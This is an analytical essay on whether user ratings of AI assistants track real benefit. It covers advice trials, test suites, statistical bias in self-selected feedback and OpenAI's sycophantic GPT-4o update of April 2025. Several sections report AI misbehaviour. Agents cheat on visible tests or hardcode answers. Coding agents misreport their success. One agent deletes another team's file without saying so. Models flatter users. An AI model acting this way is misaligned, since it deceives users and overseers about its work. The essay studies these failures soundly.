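*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI advice helps people later on. Participants talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes, then rated the conversation and said whether they meant to follow its advice. The advice covered topics such as health, careers and relationships. A control group talked about their hobbies and interests instead. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone about their mood and well-being, and whether they had done what the chatbot suggested. People readily followed the advice, but it did not improve their well-being.

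One conversation is a small influence on a person's mood over three weeks compared with everything else that affects it, so the result is not surprising. The result is also an average, which can't show whether the people who rated their conversation highly gained more than those who didn't. And because the control group also had a pleasant chat with an AI, the trial tested the effect of the advice, not of having someone to talk to. Still, no benefit appeared in this trial even though people liked the advice and acted on it, which casts doubt on the assumption a developer might make that such advice must be doing people some good.

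*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice. People seldom adopted advice that came with bad reasons. Users can evidently judge an argument in front of them, but it is harder for them to judge how the advice will affect their lives.

The closest parallel to the Cambridge-Somerville study is a month-long experiment that Fortune (2026) reported. One group regularly typed personal stories to a chatbot. At the end of the month, they rated these conversations as enjoyable and, on average, more pleasant than the control group rated theirs. But compared with the control group, they had become lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and reported slightly more symptoms of low mood. They were also eating more meals alone and seeing less of friends and family.

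Participants reported their own loneliness and could truthfully say they had enjoyed the chats, but they had no way to see that the two might be connected, because people's loneliness rises and falls for many reasons. The researchers needed a control group to show the possible connection. The experiment is still a working paper and concerns one fairly unusual use of a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about people who mostly ask for recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

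### Where ratings and results agree

Recipes are one of the better cases for treating approval as a sign of results, because cooks can see whether they have made a meal. In about 5,000 rated cooking and DIY sessions in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, people who finished the task gave the highest ratings, an average of 4.17 out of 5. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are enjoying an assistant are more likely to follow it to the last step. Reaching that step also does not prove that the food was good.

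There are signs that satisfaction also follows results in programming. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, studied 378 conversations about code from two public collections of chat logs. Models failed to follow instructions more often when users asked them to fix bugs or restructure code than when users asked for information. Satisfaction was also lower in conversations about improving existing code than in structured requests for knowledge. It declined as conversations grew longer and users spent more of their time getting mistakes corrected. We would expect this if programmers were annoyed by code that didn't work. But the kinds of task compared differ in many ways besides the quality of the answers, and users will also be satisfied with a wrong answer to a factual question if they never notice the error.

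*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. In the study, 776 people each held a ten-minute spoken conversation with one of seven voice assistants, then rated it on several six-point scales. Overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.78 with "task effectiveness", meaning how well the assistant had helped the user achieve their goal, and 0.77 with the quality of its responses. Because users rated task effectiveness themselves, this doesn't prove that satisfied users were the ones who got things done.

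Agreement between a user's ratings of effectiveness and satisfaction isn't evidence about results, because the same person gave both ratings at the same moment. If an assistant falsely says it has booked a flight, a user who believes it will rate it highly on both. The customer-service study shows the problem in practice, since its annotators' ratings of *helpfulness* were as unrelated to success as their ratings of satisfaction. Any claim that approval follows benefit must therefore be based on a measure of benefit that doesn't come from the same person's opinion.

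Gan and colleagues also compared satisfaction with a separate measure, each assistant's scores on 40 automatic tests. These scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the assistants' average satisfaction ratings. This is much higher than the correlations for individual conversations, partly because averaging over roughly 110 users per assistant removes much of the difference between generous and harsh raters. With only seven assistants, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The tests also measured what the assistants could do in general, rather than what they had done for the people who rated them.

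Despite this correlation, users gave two assistants with the same test score average ratings of 4.98 and 4.21. That difference is nearly half the gap between the most and least popular of the seven. Average approval may therefore be quite a good way to tell a strong model from a weak one but a poor way to choose between two models of similar ability, which is the choice a developer usually faces before a release.

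Bodhwani and colleagues found this limit even with the judge that could see what the agent had done. Its ranking of 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their actual success. But when two agents had nearly equal success rates, it ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time, compared with under 1 percent when the rates were far apart.

### What the tasks with a close link have in common

The table compares the findings. "Could the rater check?" refers to when the person gave the rating, since a result that arrives a month later can't affect that rating.

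| Task | Could the rater check the result? | Relation between approval and results |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, with annotators reading transcripts | No | None found (−0.15) |
| Learning competition mathematics | They could see a solution, but not how much they had learned | Weakly negative (−0.27) |
| Trip plans, data analysis and research surveys | Partly | None to weak (0.03 to 0.14) |
| Images, messages and acronyms | Partly | Changes in opinion unrelated to quality (−0.01 and 0.11) |
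| Programming with early-2025 tools | The code, but not the time saved | Developers believed they were faster but were slower |
| Policy discussions and feedback on emails | Hardly | Accurate version less popular, with no clear difference in writing or opinion change |
| Advice on personal conflicts | No | Reversed: users could prefer advice that made them less willing to make up |
| Personal advice, followed up after weeks | Not yet | People followed the advice, with no gain in well-being |
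| A month of personal conversations | They could feel lonelier, but not tell why | Reversed on average: enjoyable chats, more loneliness |
| Cooking and DIY | Mostly | Highest ratings from those who finished |
| Questions about code | Often | Lower satisfaction on some tasks where models failed more |
| Voice assistants, averaged by model | Partly | Strong across seven models (0.85), using separate tests |

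The number of weak results in the table doesn't show how common they are in everyday use, because several of the researchers were looking for a gap between ratings and measured results. The entries also measure different things, so their correlations can't be compared closely. The differences between tasks are more informative.

Ratings seem to follow results best when the person has seen the result before rating, as with the cook and the pointing task but not the customer-service annotators. Having seen the result is a stricter condition than being able to check it. A user could verify every reference in a survey of earlier research, but if they press thumbs-up after reading the first paragraph, their approval reflects only that paragraph.

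It also helps if the person knows what would have happened otherwise, which the developers in METR's trial did not. Their case shows that, on the same task, one benefit can be easy to check (code that runs) and another very hard to check (time saved).

The wording of the question probably matters too, though there is less evidence for this. In the study by Imai and colleagues, ratings of the outcome's quality followed measured results slightly better than ratings of satisfaction did. Among the job programs, answers to the most specific survey question also followed measured results best.

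These findings don't support using subject alone to predict whether ratings follow results. Mathematics, data analysis and customer service are not emotional topics, yet ratings were a poor guide to results in all three. Difficulty is a better explanation, but it doesn't account for the customer-service result, since it takes no expertise to see whether a refund has gone through. The annotators lacked information that anyone could have understood, and a more expert annotator with the same transcript would have lacked it too.

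Missing information is easier to supply than expertise. A company could show raters the customer's account with the conversation, or wait a week and ask the customer whether the money had arrived. Asking later would reveal many of the failures that a thumbs-up misses, but not the kind in the month-long chatbot experiment. People in that experiment could report that they were lonely and would still have had no reason to blame the chatbot.

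## How much of what assistants do can be checked?

A cook can taste the dish before rating the recipe, but the customer-service annotators had to rate conversations without knowing whether the refund went through. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by training on the result of an automatic check. How much this weakens the warning depends on how many requests can be checked this way and whether the answers that pass also help people.

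### A scale of checks

Some checks leave almost nothing to opinion, and others leave almost everything to it. From the firmest to the loosest, the main kinds are:

1. Formal proof. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the earlier ones. It can check a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
2. Test suite. A program runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, for example whether a sales-tax function adds the right amount to a price of $40.
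3. Reference answer. Somebody has already written down the correct answer, as with the boiling point of ethanol or the key to a chemistry exam.
4. Expert rubric. There is no single correct answer, but specialists can agree on what a good one contains. Doctors might grade a summary of a patient's history by whether it lists the allergies and current medicines.
5. Later real-world outcome. Someone has to wait and see what happens, for instance whether a patient's blood pressure is lower after six months on an exercise plan.
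6. No agreed standard. Reasonable people would disagree about the answer even after seeing its consequences, as with whether to forgive a brother or whether a poem is any good.

The order of the middle categories is debatable. A blood-pressure reading is more objective than a doctor's grade, but it arrives late and depends on much besides the exercise plan. One request can also need several kinds of check. When someone asks whether to claim a home office as a tax deduction, the assistant's account of the rule can be checked against a reference answer. An audit may later show whether the claim holds up, and only the person asking can judge whether the saving is worth the worry.

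### Training on a test suite, step by step

Take a small programming problem, which is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number once the list is in order, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even length. Before training starts, somebody writes three tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, the list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5, and a list containing only 7 should give 7. A common form of training then goes like this:

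1. The model writes several solutions, say eight. It chooses its words partly at random, so the solutions differ. Some forget to put the list in order, and some return only one of the two middle numbers when the length is even.
2. A program runs all eight against the tests. A solution that passes all three tests scores 1, and any other solution scores 0. Suppose three solutions pass.
3. The program subtracts the average score, 3/8 or 0.375, from each score. The solutions that passed end up at +0.625 and those that failed at −0.375.
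4. The program adjusts the model to make the passing solutions slightly more likely and the failing ones slightly less likely.
5. The developer repeats all this with many other problems.

The adjustment in step 4 follows the rule

change in the model ∝ Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · ∇ log *p*(*s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is one of the eight solutions, *r*ᵢ is its score, *r̄* is the average score, and ∇ log *p*(*s*ᵢ) is the direction in which to adjust the model to make that solution more likely. If all eight solutions pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves some of the time.

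Nobody reads the eight solutions, so user approval does not affect their scores. People do affect the scores earlier, when they choose the problem and write the tests. In this example nobody thought to test an empty list, so a function that crashes on one still scores 1. If the model found a way to see the tests, a function that just returns 2, 2.5 and 7 for the three test lists, without calculating anything, would also score 1.

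### How much use each check covers

The best figures on what people ask for come from OpenAI, which published *How People Use ChatGPT* with academic economists in 2025 and has since maintained a public dataset called Signals. Each month, a language model sorts a sample of one million consumer requests by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 28.1 percent of requests in September 2026 were for practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring, ideas or help with fitness. Another 21.4 percent concerned writing, 8.8 percent images and other media, and 4.6 percent programming, maths and data analysis. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts looking things up at about one message in five, which leaves roughly 17 percent for everything else, including conversation and self-expression.

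Matching each topic to the check that suits most of its requests gives a rough picture:

| Firmest check that usually applies | Kind of request | Share of consumer ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Hardly any | Near 0% |
| Test suite | Programming, maths and data analysis | 5% |
| Reference answer | Looking things up | 20% |
| Expert rubric | Writing, editing and translation | 21% |
| Later outcome | Practical guidance | 28% |
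| No agreed standard | Images and other media, conversation, the rest | 26% |

On this count, about a quarter of requests have one of the three firmest checks. The matching is crude, though, because each topic mixes different kinds of request. David Deming, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, gave a finer breakdown on his blog, forklightning. Tutoring made up 10.2 percent of messages and translation 4.5 percent. A homework problem usually has an answer key, and an assistant's translation can be compared with a professional one. Counting both as requests with reference answers would raise the total to about 40 percent. But looking things up includes shopping and recipes, which belong lower on the scale.

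Combining the two sets of figures adds some error because the shares are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that Signals samples messages directly, while the 2025 paper first sampled conversations and then took a message from each.

The larger problem is that ChatGPT's consumer plans are only part of AI use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it probably understates technical work. Technical requests fell from 13.5 percent in July 2024 to 4.6 percent in September 2026, but OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that Codex is probably drawing such work away from ChatGPT, so programmers have not necessarily given up on AI. Software development made up about 40 percent of the consumer conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied,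 and nearly everything in Cursor is code. Anthropic's Economic Index also covers how people use Claude, but Deming points out that it classifies only messages that match job tasks, so its percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's.

A finished spreadsheet is easier to check than a conversation, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it. This makes some work use easier to check, but the most common work request among Americans is for help with decisions, at 21.6 percent, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 percent in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7 percent.

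At most, these figures show that firm checks cover a minority of what people ask ChatGPT and a much larger share of what they ask a coding tool. They don't show that the rest is dangerous. Relationships and personal reflection, where Anthropic found most reason to worry, made up only 1.9 percent of messages in the 2025 paper. Some other requests without firm checks carry little risk, such as image requests, where a user who dislikes the picture can ask for another one.

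### Who can run the check

The table also overstates what a developer can check in practice. During training, the developer asks questions it already has answers to, but users usually ask questions that neither they nor the developer has the answer to. A fifth of requests may be factual, but training can improve those answers only if accuracy on exam-style questions carries over to new questions.

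Users know things that the developer learns only if they report them, such as whether a recipe made an edible dinner or how a landlord replied to a letter. A thumbs-up from someone who has just eaten the meal therefore contains information that the developer's own checks could not supply, and a developer who stopped using approval altogether would lose it.

With a large program, by contrast, the developer can run hundreds of tests that the user has neither the time nor the skill to write. The user often has to rely on the agent's report that the job is done, and sometimes that report is false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2 percent of sessions. At that rate, someone who runs 50 sessions a month would encounter about one such case a month, and might well approve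 of the work.

Both the user and the developer can check a spreadsheet formula, but neither can check advice on whether to leave a partner, at least when the user rates it. The claim that AI outputs can be checked is most reassuring when the person who can check them is also the one whose rating is used in training.

### What test suites miss

Code is the strongest case for checks, because it is easy to test and developers have a great deal of it. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked whether the people who run such projects would accept the fixes that pass. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.)

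METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a fix. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human fixes. To allow for their inconsistency, METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34 percent approval would score 50 percent of the human standard.

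Even after that adjustment, roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or didn't solve the intended problem.

The tests were still informative. METR also showed the maintainers 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found an acceptable fix for only one of those problems. Before any adjustment, they accepted between a third and a half of the fixes that passed. Passing therefore raised the chance of acceptance from about 4 percent to at least 33 percent. In the customer-service study, by contrast, success was equally likely whether or not the annotator was satisfied. A test suite can therefore be a far better training signal than an uninformed opinion, even if it is a poor measure of code quality.

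METR doesn't regard the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise a rejected fix. Newer models may also do better. Test scores seemed to be rising faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If so, the tests were becoming a worse guide as models improved, which would be worrying. But the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level, and it shrank when METR looked only at the leading model of each period.

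The obvious remedy is to score code on more than whether it passes tests. In June 2026 Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, published FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to do this. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each preparing its tasks, according to AI Beat (2026), and each task comes with a maintainer's rubric for what makes a fix acceptable. The rubrics cover more of what matters in code, but they also bring opinion back into the score. Expert opinion is not a very consistent standard, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes their own projects had once accepted.

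### Cheating on the check

A model can also pass the tests by cheating, as the fake median function does. This kind of reward hacking happens readily. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on agents built from six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing others cheat.

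Rates of cheating vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. The worst of the 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this, so anyone who checked only the free space would have been satisfied.

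The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios. This is good evidence that checks don't make cheating unavoidable and that developers can do a lot to reduce it. But Gray Swan wrote the scenarios and knew what cheating in them would look like. Elsewhere, as Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, detecting reward hacking usually depends on people or language models, and both can miss it. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. Undetected cheating earns a high score and becomes more likely, just as successful flattery does when the score comes from approval.

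Cheating in code that goes unnoticed at first is easier to expose later than flattery. Someone who suspects that the median function cheats can quickly check by trying it on a fourth list, but there is no comparable test for whether a reassuring answer about a marriage was flattery.

### Proofs and research proposals

Training and testing models works very differently at the two ends of the scale. At the top, a proof checker can reliably check any number of proofs, regardless of how persuasive they sound, as one did for the roughly 100 million that AlphaProof generated.

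Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Someone still has to make sure it is the statement people cared about. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so a carelessly worded theorem about fractions can be true only because of that convention. A mathematician can usually find such a mistake by reading the statement, which is much shorter than the proof.

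Research proposals are among the hardest assistant outputs to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score model-written proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. At first the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time. After the discussion, agreement among those who felt strongly confident was 68 percent. On the 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, agreement was an estimated 77 percent.

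The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite in 60 percent of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the model, since the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model did little reasoning and no web searches.

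More time might improve the scores, but they still wouldn't be checked against research results, because nobody carried out the proposed projects. A model that disagreed with the researchers may therefore sometimes have been right. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, because the labels for its 1,099 machine-learning proposals come from reviewers' soundness scores. Expert verdicts also take a lot of time. At ten minutes each, 100 million of them would take nearly 17 million hours.

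### Checking an outcome is not checking an effect

The results of the social programs were quite easy to check. McCord could look up whether a court had convicted a man, and the earnings of job trainees were just as measurable. The programs therefore didn't go wrong because nobody could check their results, and they give us no reason to conclude that AI is safer wherever somebody can.

The participants lacked a comparison and enough time. The treated boys' court appearances meant little until someone also counted the controls', and the possible harm in middle age could not have shown up in any data before about the 1960s.

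A good test suite for a bug avoids both problems. The tests fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code, so they compare *Y*₀ with *Y*₁ without any wait. Few checks lower on the scale do this. A fitness app may accurately record that a user's blood pressure fell after the assistant suggested a new diet, but to make the comparison, the developer would also need readings from similar users who got different suggestions.

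Even a good test suite shows only that the code meets a standard. It doesn't show that the person who received the code is better off, unless meeting the standard was all they needed. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, developers lost time when they used AI tools.

### Does skill at checkable tasks improve advice?

Even if only a minority of requests can be firmly checked, the case against the warning would be much stronger if training on those requests also improved answers to the rest. A model that has learned from millions of maths and coding problems to work carefully and catch its own mistakes might do the same when someone asks about a pension, which is partly a question of arithmetic.

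A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model further on maths and code alone, then compare how people fare after following each copy's advice. The existing evidence is much less direct. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance when choosing the better of two research proposals, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents' work. This suggests that skill at completing tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement. But 92 pairs are too few to rule out a modest ability, and Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Choosing between research proposals is also very different from advising someone about a pension.

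There is more evidence that *bad* habits carry over. Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Vaid observed something similar in agents that had only seen another agent's cheat accepted. Seventy percent of them cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. If a model can learn from a faulty test that passing matters more than doing the job, a lot of training on tests could make its advice worse.

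Even if the skill carries over, the assistant's answers may not reflect it. In Naveed and Fain's quiz test, the most agreeable version of the model gave in to wrong answers far more often than the accurate version, although both had the same knowledge. Better reasoning might help an assistant work out that a user is wrong about a quarrel with their sister, but training on maths and code doesn't particularly encourage it to tell them. If the developer also trains it on approval, that training may discourage it from doing so.

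## Does feedback from millions of users reveal harm or hide it?

Someone who asks an assistant about a pension may never learn whether the advice was good, but the developer can look at reactions from many users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and a harm that none of them noticed might still show up in their combined reactions. Whether it does depends on the kind of mistakes those reactions contain.

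Some mistakes are random, such as when a user presses the wrong button or is in a bad mood. These errors go in both directions and largely cancel out. If users approve of half of a model's answers, a random sample of 100 ratings will typically miss that figure by about 5 percentage points, while a random sample of 10 million will typically miss it by less than 0.02 points.

Systematic errors go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. If people overrate flattering answers by half a point on average, a million more ratings will only give a more precise estimate of the inflated score. User feedback can be systematically wrong because the people who give it differ from those who don't, and because even the most careful rater may be unable to see how much an answer helped them.

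### How few answers get a rating

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 software developers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6 percent) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they rated at least one turn in 2 percent of conversations. Nam and colleagues think people rarely give ratings because they don't want to interrupt their work.

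Meta got more feedback from its public research chatbots. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users liked 4 percent of the larger model's turns and disliked about 3 percent, which still left more than nine in ten unrated. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31 percent of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Visitors to a research demonstration are probably more willing to rate it than people with a deadline.

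The reactions an AI developer gets depend heavily on how it collects them. Claude's users gave a thumbs-up to about 80 percent of the conversations they rated. But when Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of programmers' follow-up messages, about 7 percent of all turns were negative and only 1 percent positive. Programmers have to report failing code to get it fixed, but they can carry on without comment when it works. The figures come from different products with different users, so they aren't directly comparable, but a company could easily get a favorable impression from its rating buttons and an unfavorable one from its chat logs. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) finds thumbs-down easy to explain by frustration but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up.

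### What ten million ratings are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much damage this kind of self-selection does. For any set of ratings,

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

*N* is the number of answers the model gave, and *n* is the number that users rated. The error is the average rating among rated answers minus the average if users had rated every answer. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much opinions of the answers vary. The most important term is *ρ*, the correlation between whether an answer gets a rating and how favourable the user's opinion of it is. If the people who rate are just like the people who don't, *ρ* is close to zero. The formula is exact algebra, so it holds however the ratings were collected.

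Suppose a model gives 1 billion answers, users rate 10 million of them, and *ρ* is 0.01, which most researchers would call negligible. Suppose also that half of all the answers please the user. Scoring those as 1 and the rest as 0 makes *σ* equal to 0.5. The middle term is √99, or about 9.95, so

error ≈ 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

The ratings will show 55 percent approval when the true figure is 50 percent. The usual margin of error for 10 million ratings is about 0.03 percentage points, so the developer would be extremely confident in a number that was off by more than 150 times that margin.

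A small difference in how often users rate good and bad experiences is enough to produce such an error. In this example, users rate 1.1 percent of the answers that please them and 0.9 percent of the answers that don't, which gives 5.5 million favourable ratings and 4.5 million unfavourable ones.

A random sample of *m* answers, all of them rated, would typically be off by about *σ*/√*m*. Setting this equal to the error above gives the size of the random sample that would be just as accurate:

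*m* ≈ *n*/(*N* − *n*) × 1/*ρ*² = 1/99 × 10,000 ≈ 101

The 10 million ratings are therefore about as informative as 100 random ones. Growth doesn't help either, because if the number of answers and the number of ratings both rise tenfold, *n*/(*N* − *n*) stays the same. Halving *ρ* would make the ratings as informative as about 400 random ones. But Meng points out that nobody can estimate *ρ* from the ratings alone, because they contain nothing about the answers people didn't rate. A developer would have to pick some answers at random, persuade nearly all of those users to rate them, and compare the results with the ratings users volunteered.

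Similar losses have happened in surveys. Using data from the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a *ρ* of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million self-selected voters estimate his support about as accurately as answers from 400 randomly chosen ones. Trump supporters only had to be 0.1 percentage points less likely to answer for this to happen, according to Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020).

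In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults vaccinated against COVID-19 by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In April, the survey had been no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was much more accurate.

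*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to that paper, objects that the Facebook survey was meant to catch sudden changes in small areas, which does require many responses. This matters for AI because developers mostly want to know whether one version is better than another, and a constant bias would cancel out of that comparison. But bias can change over time. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it got the trend wrong as well as the level. Its ranking of the states agreed poorly with official figures in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) and fairly well in May (0.78). Biased data can therefore be good enough for comparisons, but it is hard to know when it is.

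### If everybody rated everything

If users rated every answer, *n* would equal *N* and the error from self-selection would disappear. The developer would know exactly what people approved of, but would still have to work out whether it benefited them. With approval and benefit on the same scale,

average rating − average benefit = error from self-selection + average approval-benefit gap

and extra ratings can reduce only the first of these two terms. Meng attaches a similar condition to the formula, which applies only when the recorded answers can be trusted. People generally know whether they have had a vaccination. The young men in the JTPA program didn't know what the training had done to their wages, and surveying every one of them would have produced a more precise version of the same wrong impression.

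### What the numbers are good for

Large numbers are much more useful when a developer assigns versions at random, as in an A/B test. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* if each group contains about

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people, where *p* is the share of people who have the outcome. With 253 men in each group and an outcome that affects about half of them, as in Cambridge-Somerville, *d* comes to nearly 13 percentage points. The gap in repeat offending was only about 7 points, so the study was too small to detect it reliably. With 10 million users in each group, a developer could detect a difference of 0.06 points.

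Tests on millions of users can also detect rare harms. A test needs about 1.6 million people in each group to detect a 10% increase in a harm that affects one user in 1,000. Few social experiments could recruit that many people, but a popular assistant already has enough users.

A test that compares thumbs-up rates can still mislead, because a new version may change which users leave ratings. In the earlier example, users rated 1.1 percent of the answers that pleased them. If a warmer version raised that to 1.2 percent and changed nothing else, measured approval would rise from 55 to 57 percent even though no more users were pleased. With millions of ratings, that increase would easily be statistically significant.

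An average can also hide what happens to a small group. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In a test with a million users per version, that would be about 700 people in each group. Suppose every user rated the assistant, and a new version made all 700 switch from thumbs-up to thumbs-down. Overall approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points, and probably nobody would delay a launch over that. The same test could reveal the harm if the developer instead counted the users whose conversations showed signs of psychosis. If it found 700 in one group and 800 in the other, the difference would be larger than chance usually produces.

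Complaints are also useful for finding particular faults, which doesn't require a representative sample. For *BlenderBot 3*, crowdworkers who reviewed the ratings agreed with 79 percent of users' dislikes and 70 percent of their likes, so a dislike was fairly good evidence that something had gone wrong. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and reported that it made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). Cursor has a similar idea, that users' reactions serve as bug reports. However, such reports only cover the mistakes that users recognise.

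### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had an A/B test, thumbs-up data and hundreds of millions of users when it released the best-documented sycophantic model so far, an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

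Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Before a launch, staff also talk to the model to see how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and too extravagant in its praise of users. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI says that testers never explicitly flagged it and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

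OpenAI's managers launched the model because its numbers were good, despite a few people's unease, and the company later said this was the wrong decision. Lambert has some sympathy, since AI researchers are used to trusting what they can measure, and this model looked good on almost everything measured. He also wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test may have been right about most conversations but still a bad reason to launch.

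The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users started complaining immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Lambert estimates that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

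OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal. The Times reports more bluntly that staff found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

Later reporting suggests that training on user preferences went beyond one new signal. According to Wall Street Journal passages quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People involved said that early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users loved the model, so engineers kept using the method for later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing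 it could make the model unsafe.

Users in the A/B test liked HH, but the public ridiculed it within hours, perhaps partly because the critics were often reading other people's conversations. A person who shares a business idea may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, but a stranger who sees a screenshot of the exchange has no reason to be flattered and can see how silly it is. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises in training when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Outside judges, like the customer-service annotators, may not know whether the refund arrived, but their distance from the conversation helps them detect flattery.

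### What the rollback left in place

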